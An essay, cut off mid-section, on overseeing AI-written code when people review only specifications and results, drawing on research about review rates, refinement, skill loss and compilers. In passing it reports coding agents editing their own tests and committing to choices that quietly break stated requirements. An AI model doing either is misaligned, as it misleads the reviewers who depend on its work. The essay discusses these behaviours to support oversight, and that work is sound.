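# Human Oversight of AI-Written Software When People Review Only the Intent

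## What a reviewer can and cannot see from the level of intent

Human oversight of AI-written software means deciding whether a program written by an AI model is fit to run. In many teams this has meant code review, in which a programmer reads the changed lines before they go into the product. A growing number of people instead tell a coding agent (an AI model that can edit files, run commands and test its own output) what the software should do, check its plan and its results, and never open the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme version, in which the user forgets that the code exists. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a user who "has intent but never inspects the implementation".

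Professionals do this too. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports on a team at OpenAI that spent five months on an internal product while the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The product had daily users inside the company and test users outside it. A team at the company StrongDM has a rule that people neither write nor review code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a production healthcare platform. She could not have written it herself, so she could not realistically control it by reading all of the source.

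Intent-level review means checking a program's specification, plan and observed results without reading the code.

### The layers under a request

A program can be described at several levels, or layers. For example, the specification for a website's login check might be one sentence: "Let the user in if and only if the password is right."

| Layer | The login check at this layer | Who usually looks at it |
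|---|---|---|
| English request | "Add a login page to the customer site" | The person who wants it |
| Specification | Let the user in if and only if the password is right | The reviewer |
| Source code | A function that fetches the stored record and compares it with what the user typed | The agent; the reviewer sees test results |
| Libraries | Other people's code for scrambling passwords and querying the database | Hardly anyone on the project |
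| Machine code | The processor instructions that a compiler makes from the source and the libraries | A few specialists |
| Hardware | The chip, with its memory caches and its clock | The manufacturer |

A specification is useful because of what it leaves out. In the standard account, given by Lampson (2020) in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, it describes what a system does, including everything its users need to know, but not how it does it. A file system's specification describes a file as a sequence of bytes. The implementation, meaning the code that does the work, has data blocks, index blocks, caches and a procedure for recovering from crashes. Someone saving a letter doesn't need to know about any of these, but an attacker may be very interested in them.

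### What the person approves

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) study a typical arrangement. An agent drafts a specification, then a plan, then a list of tasks, and the user must approve each before the next begins. A second agent checks every document against a fixed list of defects. A third carries out the tasks and may change only the files on its list. An automatic inventory then looks for undeclared changes. The design is careful, but almost every control is an instruction to the model it constrains.

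Review at the level of intent can catch ambiguous requests. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. One sample output shows which is meant, and the reviewer can check it without reading code. Intent-level review can also expose the more serious mistake of building the wrong thing. For that reason, Ankit Jain, who runs a company that sells tools to engineering teams, argues in *How to Kill the Code Review* that people should focus on specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria. The technical publisher O'Reilly adds that qualities such as scalability and auditability rarely show in the code, so people who read the code usually miss them too.

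Some failures are easy to notice, such as the failed tests, execution errors and visibly wrong results that *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) mentions. The paper also cites earlier research in which developers had trouble telling correct from incorrect AI work but remained confident in their judgement. Without obvious signs of failure, developers rely on assumptions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies two relevant ones: that an agent's plan accurately reflects what the agent then does, and that passing tests guarantee correct code.

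A reviewer cannot safely rely on either the task description or the tests. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but later commits to one that does not, for a reason the agent finds acceptable. The requirement remains in the task description, so a reviewer who rereads it will find nothing wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that agents may also modify their own tests.

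### Specification and refinement

One formal idea makes the position more exact. A behaviour is a sequence of steps that a system could take, as seen from outside. Write Beh(p) for the set of all behaviours of a program p, and S for the set of behaviours that the specification allows. Then p meets the specification when

Beh(p) ⊆ S,

that is, when everything the program can do is something the specification permits. For the login check a behaviour is one attempt, consisting of an account, a typed password and an answer. S contains the answer "in" when the typed password is the account's own, and "out" in every other case. A program that admits a single wrong password on a single account has a behaviour outside S, and so fails to meet the specification, however rarely anyone types that password.

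This relation is called refinement, and it is transitive. If the machine code refines the source code and the source code refines the specification, the machine code refines the specification. Lampson explains that one proves a single refinement by finding a function from the states of the code to the states of the specification, and showing that each step of the code either matches a step the specification permits or changes nothing visible. He thought the full proof was seldom worth the labour, but he was writing before AI models could produce such proofs.

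A subset relation only limits what a program may do, so a weak specification allows poor programs. Lahiri gives a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The login sentence would have the same flaw if it said "only if" instead of "if and only if", because a program that locks everyone out would then satisfy it. A proof also cannot establish whether S is the right set. Lampson asks what standard S could be judged against, and Lahiri answers that the user is the only one.

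Secrecy causes a subtler problem. Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of outputs reveals nothing about the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement of this one, because the original system already allowed all of its behaviours, yet it reveals the secret. Secrecy depends on the whole set of possible behaviours, so a refinement that keeps only some of them can destroy it.

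Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, build the same trap into a login manager written in B, a formal language with machine-checked refinement. One operation lists the existing accounts, in any order. Their imaginary malicious developer sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess, and in descending order if not. Every list is correct, so the refinement is valid. But each call reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about the password, and a developer who controls the guess can halve the range of possible passwords each time. For a password of eight random printable characters, 53 calls are enough. Jaeger and Hardin then tighten the specification so that the list may depend only on the set of accounts. Their next refinement is also valid, but it leaks the password through a delay of 10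 units of time for one answer and 20 for the other.

### Programs that look the same

The reviewer sees the specification and the plan, the test results, perhaps a demonstration, and the agent's own summary of its work. We call this evidence α(p). The reviewer does not see the program's behavior, Beh(p). A program is harmful if the person responsible for it would refuse it if they fully understood it. A failure is invisible when a harmful program p looks the same to the reviewer as some program q that is not harmful, so that α(p) = α(q).

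Because the verdict depends only on α, either both programs go into use or neither does, and studying the summary more carefully does not change this. Making α show a difference between p and q can help, as can preventing the process from producing p.

Sometimes the harmful program meets the specification S, and the fault lies in S. At other times the program violates S and α does not reveal it, usually because α contains tests where a proof is needed. For example, a login check that accepts one extra master password will pass unless a test happens to use that password. There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ passwords of eight printable characters, and a test suite covers perhaps a few dozen. A proof that Beh(p) ⊆ S would rule out the master password, but it would not fix a weak S.

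The login check can pass review and still be unsafe in at least five ways:

- The specification leaves a decision open: it sets no limit on wrong guesses, and the finished program lets an attacker make millions.
- The harm lies in a property of a lower layer: the program compares passwords letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, so the response time reveals how many letters were right.
- Someone tampers with the program after review, by breaking into the server that turns the approved source into machine code and adding a master password there.
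- A dependency is bad: the library that the agent installed to handle passwords also sends copies of them to a stranger.
- The test shares the code's mistake: the agent treats an empty password as right for accounts that have not set one, and writes a test that expects exactly this.

The question is which harmful programs share a summary with a harmless one, and how anyone could tell them apart once nobody reads the code. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* suggests an easy first step: have a second agent attack the draft specification by looking for ways a program could meet the written criteria and still violate the intent. That might well reveal the missing limit on guesses, but it has no bearing on the server.

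### The case for working this way

People have long accepted work that they could not inspect. Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a 2025 talk by one of the company's researchers, gives examples from ordinary management. A chief technology officer can write acceptance tests for a specialist's work without understanding how it was done. Product managers try out the feature, and chief executives check the figures in the accounts that they understand. Programmers rely on compilers without reading the output. The talk advises finding a layer that a person can verify without knowing what lies beneath it. And once an agent produces a week's work at a time, a team that insists on following every line gives up most of the gain.

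Anthropic's own example was a 22,000-line change to its reinforcement learning code, much of which its model Claude wrote. People spent days on the requirements, designed stress tests, and gave the system inputs and outputs that a person could easily check. The speaker allowed one exception for technical debt (shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder), which only someone who knows the implementation can judge. The system also ran entirely offline, so the team could be confident that it raised no security problem, which the designer of a login check cannot assume.

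Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, proposes keeping people closer to the work than pure vibe coding does. People run the "why loop", which turns ideas into working software, and agents run the "how loop" of code and tests. When the code is bad, Morris argues that people should repair the specifications, checks and guidance the agent worked from, rather than just asking for another attempt. This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on somebody noticing that the code is bad.

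The comparisons with compilers and with staff both have a weakness. A compiler starts from source code with a precise meaning, whereas *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* observes that agents infer intent the user left underspecified. Unlike staff, agents cannot answer for what they do. Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years' experience, is uneasy about this in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*. Willison no longer reads every line that agents write, even for production systems, and treats them like another team in a large company, whose image-resizing service one uses from its documentation and looks inside only when something goes wrong. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lacks the professional reputation that a human team has to protect. Willison relies instead on a run of good results, and each good result that nobody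 checked makes it easier to skip the next check, even if that check would have found a serious fault.

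## How much AI-written code people still read, and what reading provided

Few teams go as far as StrongDM, where people do not read code at all. In most companies, someone still approves each change before it joins the product. The change usually comes as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague can comment on, send back or accept ("merge"). AI has made pull requests larger and more numerous, but reviewers have no more time to read them than before.

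At Meta, the average change a person put into the codebase grew by 105.9% in a year, measured in significant lines of code, and each developer submitted 51% more changes per month. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the extra changes to AI agents. If both growth figures apply to the same changes, a developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, a shrinking share of changes gets a review within 24 hours, and in some large groups thousands are waiting for review.

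Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a steeper rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But line count is close to the right measure of the review burden, because anyone who wants to read everything has to read the superfluous lines too.

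*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but with twice as many changes, that still means twice as many reverts, and developers only revert the faults they notice.

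### How closely people read

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. So much of what these teams call manual review is already close to intent-level review. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and would benefit from a finding that human reviewers cannot cope, but that would not obviously explain why so many respondents reported manual review.

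Open-source projects often have no record of a person reviewing an AI agent's code, but the same is true of code that people wrote. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, and in most of the rest only other AI agents had taken part. People took part in reviewing about 16%. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' work with human work, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those that people wrote. The comments differed more, with orders to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, making up 26% of people's comments on agents' work and under 2% on human work.

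*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the usual figure for human-written ones. In 40.1% of cases, though, the only person who reviewed an agent's code was the one who had requested it, compared with 21.5% for human work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if the requester counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the requester counts as an author checking their own work. The requester did not write the code and so reads it fresh, but may also want it merged.

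Code from the heaviest users of agents seems to get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI developers' public repositories, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears under a different weighting of contributors. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so their habits account for some of the difference.

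Reviewers may also relax with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written work in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. But they did not measure code quality, and the agents were improving at the time, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code was better. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not find the expected shift towards lower-effort wording in the comments.

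### What reading provided

Code review did more than find bugs, though people who argue about giving it up often assume that finding bugs was its purpose. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft expected from review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions by subject. Finding defects was the main reason for reviewing for 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects. Most of those were about small slips in logic, such as an overlooked corner case, and just five were about security. The largest group of comments (29%) suggested improvements that didn't affect correctness, such as making the code more readable or removing unused parts.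 The next largest group was questions and answers about what a change was for.

In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani takes the 14% as evidence that review was never mostly about bugs. He says the other comments are about teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping to the team's norms. That somewhat overstates the teaching, since only 12 comments were specifically about transferring knowledge. Better evidence comes from the interviews, in which all but one of the developers described review as a way of learning. Authors learned from reviewers' suggestions, reviewers learned about parts of the system they had never worked on, and some managers used review to make sure that more than one person understood each part. Reviewers also checked that new code followed the team's conventions, which helps a design stay consistent when many people add to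 it. As a share of comments, the 14% is a poor guide to the value of finding bugs, since one comment that stops a password leak may be worth more than all the remarks about readability.

The managers also wanted nobody to be able to change the code "secretly", and for oversight this reason may matter more than any of these. A person reading a change can notice something nobody thought to look for. A test exposes the login check's master password only by trying it, but someone reading the function would see a second password in it and ask why it was there.

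Reading code does not reveal every security problem, even when people do it well. A reader might notice a rule that accepts empty passwords, and an expert might recognise the danger in comparing passwords letter by letter. A missing limit on guesses is harder to spot because there is no faulty line to notice. The source code would not show that somebody had broken into the server that builds the program, and few teams read the code of the libraries they install.

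What a review provides also depends on how well the reviewer knows the code. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that people familiar with the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code.

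### Why AI-written code is hard to review

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) describes this as a control gate built into ordinary programming, which disappears when a reviewer only has to approve an AI-written change that has already passed its tests. The reviewer can misunderstand the code, approve it anyway, and get no sign of the mistake.

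Reviewers therefore have to judge how well they understand something, which people do badly. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers. People overestimate their understanding of how things work more than they overestimate their knowledge of facts or procedures, and reviewers need that understanding. It is easier to know that the login function compares two passwords than to explain what happens when the stored record is missing or when two requests arrive together.

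Faults in AI-written code may also be harder to see. People make mistakes through slips, overload or applying a rule in the wrong place, and a second person who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing. A language model writes code by predicting what is likely to come next, so its mistakes tend to look as if they belong there. Many coding models are also trained with rewards for code that passes tests, which leaves the faults that tests do not expose.

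Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and so check it less, adds to this. It leads to errors of commission, where someone accepts a wrong suggestion, such as the letter-by-letter comparison, and errors of omission, where someone fails to notice what the system left out, such as the limit on guesses. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey comparing software work with and without AI, suggests that engineers now trust AI-written code more than code written by people, and that reading code is becoming less relevant as a result.

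Spinellis argues mainly from general psychology and offers no measurements of people reviewing AI code, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reviewers were not especially good at catching faults in human-written code either. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, bugs that capable engineers had missed.

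### Learning, and repairing what breaks

Reviewers can judge code only if they have learned to understand it, and AI assistance seems to interfere with that learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and supply a correct answer on request, and the others worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

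The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic reports that the gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The group without AI had run into more errors while working, and Anthropic suspects that they learned by fixing them.

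Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
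| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Two participants let the assistant write their code, asked a few follow-up questions, and scored 86% on the quiz. Two people are too few to show that the questions made the difference, and participants chose their own way of working, so the curious ones might have done well anyway. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure how much either group would remember a month later. The experiment also studied engineers learning something new, so it does not show that experienced engineers lose old skills by delegating. However, someone who never opens the code has even less chance of learning from it than these participants did.

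The weakness in debugging matters most when a system fails. Suppose the login check starts refusing some customers. An engineer who has read the code may remember that the system stores older accounts' passwords in a different format, and look there first. One who knows only the specification can confirm that the customers typed the right passwords, but has no such clue about where to look for the fault.

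In *Comprehension Debt* (2026), Osmani defines the term as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. The essay retells the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's account of a student team that got stuck in its seventh week. The students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else, and nobody could explain why they had made particular design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes something similar at a much more experienced organisation: "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

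An agent can do much of the diagnosis itself. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The engineer could check the answer without understanding the code, by seeing whether the crashes stopped. There is no such check for a login page that secretly sends passwords to a stranger, because the page keeps working and nobody asks for a diagnosis.

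### Whether every change needs a reader

Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code, but no longer does. Every change still needs some form of review and a person who answers for releasing it, but that person need not read all of it. Osmani thinks a team can stop reading sooner when unread code is easier to check and failures that the checks miss are easier to undo. A new layout for a help page is easy to check by looking at it, and the old one is easy to restore. For code that checks logins, a few tests take little effort, but thorough testing takes much more, and nobody can undo the theft of a password. Osmani discloses a role in building a coding tool.

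Others worry that teams that stop reviewing code will lose more than a way to catch bugs. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) wants AI to take over the routine parts of review so that people can concentrate on judgement. He warns that full automation would remove a way of teaching junior engineers and sharing ownership, and adds that teams had neglected good reviewing long before AI. In an earlier Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed.

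In a reply titled *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Rachel Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, accepts that these benefits matter but thinks a finished pull request is a poor place to get them. In her view, teams should consider alternatives before they build one, and juniors should learn how experienced engineers think by working beside them as they think through a problem. Teams can turn important design rules into automatic checks and keep human review for exceptions, such as a change to the architecture, a sensitive security boundary, or anything the team feels unsure about.

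This argument is persuasive about teaching and design, where talking earlier is probably better than commenting later. But talking earlier is a weaker safeguard against what an agent does after the meeting. Two engineers can design the login check together, agree on every important point, and still not know about the rule for empty passwords that the agent added afterward. Reviewing by exception also requires someone to recognise which changes are exceptions. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

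In *Software 2.0*, the software developer Aaron Stannard says he has stopped reading most of the code in ShellSyntaxTree, a program that works out the structure of typed computer commands. Mistakes in it have security consequences because an AI assistant called Netclaw relies on it to decide whether a command matches one that its user has already approved. If ShellSyntaxTree misreads a command, Netclaw may run something the user never allowed. Stannard writes specifications, collects examples and leaves the programming to agents, which once worked for about two and a half days without a break.

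Stannard gives three reasons why this works. The program has a narrow job, which is to describe commands without judging whether they are safe, and it rejects any that are too complicated to analyse. It can be tested in under a minute on thousands of recorded commands with known correct answers. And since Stannard also develops Netclaw, errors that turn up there quickly become new test cases. Stannard adds that most projects lack these properties, and that people should still read most AI-written code, especially in applications that handle user data and secrets.

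The refusal rule is a strength, but the other two reasons are weaker against an attacker. The original examples came from commands that AI models had run in ordinary use, whereas an attacker would look for a command unlike any of them. Feedback from Netclaw is also lopsided, because users annoyed by an unnecessary approval request may report it, but they may see nothing on the screen when Netclaw wrongly runs a command without asking. By Osmani's two criteria, the program is easy to check, but a wrongly approved command that deletes files or sends them to someone may be very hard to undo.

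### Choosing which changes to read

If people can read only some of the changes, they need a way to choose which ones. If five of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and a team picks 100 to read at random, each faulty change has a 90% chance of going unread. The chance that all five go unread is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the team will read at least one faulty change about 41% of the time. If the team misses half of the faults in the changes it reads, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

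Choosing which changes to read by risk can do far better. Meta uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. We can apply these rates to the same 1,000 changes, assuming for simplicity that each fault has an independent 60% chance of being flagged.

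| | 100 changes at random | The 100 riskiest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes read, on average | 0.5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chance of reading at least one | 41% | 99% |
| Chance of finding at least one, if the reader misses half | 23% | 83% |
| Chance that at least one fault gets through, if the reader misses half | Almost 100% | 99.8% |

If the team chose changes at random, it would have to read 600 of them to include three of the five faulty ones on average. But the last row matters most when an attacker needs only one fault, and risk-based reading hardly helps in that case. It greatly reduces the number of faults but does not make it likely that none remain.

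Meta also uses the same score to let changes through without a human reader. By default, a person's change can skip human review only if it scores among the safest 5% and meets other conditions. Some kinds of agent-written change qualify if they score in the safest half, but they must be narrow, repetitive jobs with no incidents in the previous 60 days. An AI reviewer must also approve them. The system has put 331,720 changes into the codebase. The incident rate among the changes it reviewed is a fiftieth of the rate among other changes, but it picks changes that look safe, so the rate would probably be low even if its review added nothing. Adams and colleagues do not present the comparison as causal. They acknowledge that automated review may reduce how much developers learn from one another, but they judge the trade-off favourable so far because the changes it handles differ from those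 that people usually review.

A risk score also relies on past incidents, so it works well for faults of the same kind but much less well for new kinds of fault or for harmful changes that someone has deliberately made to look small and dull. Nobody can arrange to keep a change out of a random sample, which can also reveal serious faults among the changes that the score rates as safe. A team that uses risk scores to choose what to read therefore has good reason to spend part of its time on a random selection of the rest. Finding no serious faults in that selection is limited reassurance, because even with 28 serious faults among 1,000 changes, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

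## Why people stopped reading machine code, and whether the reasons carry over to AI

People who want to leave AI-written code unread often point to compilers, whose output almost nobody reads. The strength of this precedent depends on why programmers stopped reading machine code and what made it safe to stop.

### How FORTRAN won over its doubters

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine language or in assembly language, which gives the machine's instructions readable names. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, one of the first compilers to come into wide use. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that programmers expected little from "automatic programming", then the term for any system that took over part of their work. Most such systems slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. Promoters had also claimed "almost human abilities"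 for systems that proved clumsy, inefficient and full of exceptions.

The doubts about compilers were mainly about speed. Backus believed programmers might well reject FORTRAN if its machine code ran only half as fast as code written by a person, so his team put most of its effort into making the compiler's output efficient. In a 1978 talk, *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus says the compiler often rearranged a program so radically that the team suspected an error, studied the machine code carefully, and found it was correct. So some of the first people to trust a compiler had read the machine code it produced.

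Its users had less time for that. In *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, George Ryckman, an early user at General Motors, describes how the programmer moved the cards that the compiler had punched into the card reader, pushed "GO", and hoped. IBM released the compiler in April 1957 with many bugs still in it. Users reported them by telegram, letter and telephone, and the team sent correction cards to every installation. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for some 66 IBM 704 computers.

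Backus thought the main reason was economic, since programming and debugging could make up three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. Programmers adopted FORTRAN while it was still unreliable because it saved so much work, and their heavy use then helped make the compiler reliable. Many companies now use coding agents because they also save so much work.

### What made the habit safe

A FORTRAN program had a defined meaning. The language's manual was only 51 pages long, but a programmer could use it to work out what a program should compute. If the machine code computed something else, the compiler was at fault, and nobody had to ask what the programmer had in mind.

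Compiler output is also repeatable. The same version with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same instructions, so test results still hold when someone recompiles the program, and anyone who finds a compiler bug can reproduce it for the compiler's developers.

Finally, many people use the same compiler. Suppose a compiler bug breaks one program in 100,000. A programmer who writes 100 programs has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it. But 10,000 such programmers will encounter it about ten times in total, and one good report lets the compiler's developers fix it for everyone.

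Developers of the most critical aircraft software must still verify some machine code. Under DO-178C, the guidance that regulators use when they approve aircraft software, Level A covers programs whose failure could be catastrophic. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, quotes the Level A rule that if a compiler adds machine code that is not directly traceable to the source, the developer must verify that code too. For example, a compiler may insert a call to a library function that copies memory, although no such call appears in the source.

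AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) takes 545 pages to cover one version of one Ada compiler. It goes through the language feature by feature, then through combinations such as a loop inside a condition, and finally through extra checks for code that has no counterpart in the source. The study is useful only because that compiler translates each construct predictably. Nobody could write such a study for an AI model that may answer the same request with different code each time.

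### How often compilers are wrong

Ordinary compilers have more bugs than most of their users notice. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with a tool called Csmith. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong machine code for others without warning. Several were in routine use for safety-critical devices.

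The version of GCC that came with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux had a bug that made it compile a five-line function incorrectly. The function checked whether 1 was greater than 255, and the compiled program returned true. Someone reading the source code would have found nothing wrong.

Csmith writes random C programs. It builds each one piece by piece from a grammar and throws away any piece that could leave the program without a single clear meaning. This is hard because the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, where the standard puts no limit on what the program may do, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler can choose between several options. When run, each program prints one number calculated from the final values of its variables.

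Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers the compiled versions produced. If two versions produced different numbers, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually showed which. The vote would fail if most of the compilers had the same error, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers lead to the same wrong result.

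They also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. LLVM 1.9 produced wrong code for about 0.2% of the tests, LLVM 2.4 for 7.5% and LLVM 2.8 for 0.0002%. Random programs are much stranger than ordinary ones, so few users would have seen errors this often. Still, someone with good reason to trust one version could have been badly wrong about a later one.

CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved its main translation steps correct, did far better. Csmith found six silent errors in an unproved part of CompCert that prepares the source code for the rest of the compiler. It also found two cases where CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, though another tool caught the bad instructions. It found no bugs in the stage that rewrites programs to make them faster, where every other compiler had them. Errors in that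 stage often come from overlooking a condition that makes a rewrite unsafe, and a proof cannot be completed until someone has dealt with that condition. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing the latest development version had turned up no wrong code.

Developers fixed most of the bugs that Csmith found in GCC and LLVM, and by 2019 a million tests in one night found no bugs in LLVM. YARPGen, a new generator described in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020), then found more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that a compiler correctly handles programs unlike those the generator produces.

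AI has since made this kind of testing much easier. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) had AI models write a random tester for ptxas, the compiler that produces the final machine code for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Lebar never looked at the tester's code. Within three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, and a week later the total was about 80, though some of the errors probably shared a cause.

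Lebar then spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on Claude agents that read LLVM's source code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs. The agents were sometimes wrong, and the bugs they found were less serious on average than those found by random testing. But in one alarming case, LLVM could take a single write to memory that other parts of a program must see all at once and split it into two. Lebar expects that this would usually do no harm but occasionally corrupt data, so the people affected would struggle to find the cause.

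Trusting compilers has mostly worked for programmers because ordinary programs use well-tested features in well-tested combinations. Yang and colleagues warn that people who write unusual code, or generate code automatically, can run into compiler bugs quite often.

### Where a coding agent differs

The biggest difference is the language people use to give the instructions. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against instructing machines in ordinary language at all, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in English or Dutch. He wrote that the "naturalness" of our native language comes down to how easily we can use it for "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

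Dijkstra also doubted that giving machines instructions in ordinary language would save people work. Communication takes effort on both sides, so the machine could do more work without people doing less. As evidence, he said that mathematics stalled in Greece because it relied on words and pictures, and advanced after Descartes, Leibniz and others gave it symbols.

Dijkstra suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. That now looks too pessimistic, since AI models write working programs from English requests every day. His point about hidden nonsense has held up better. The instruction "Let the user in if and only if the password is right" is about as precise as English gets, but it leaves open what should happen when an account has no password.

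A compiler rejects some incomplete instructions, whereas a coding agent may fill the gap with a guess. Backus recounts that a laboratory received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 cards in April 1957, guessed that it was the FORTRAN compiler, and tried it on a test program. The printer produced a message identifying a statement that was missing a comma.

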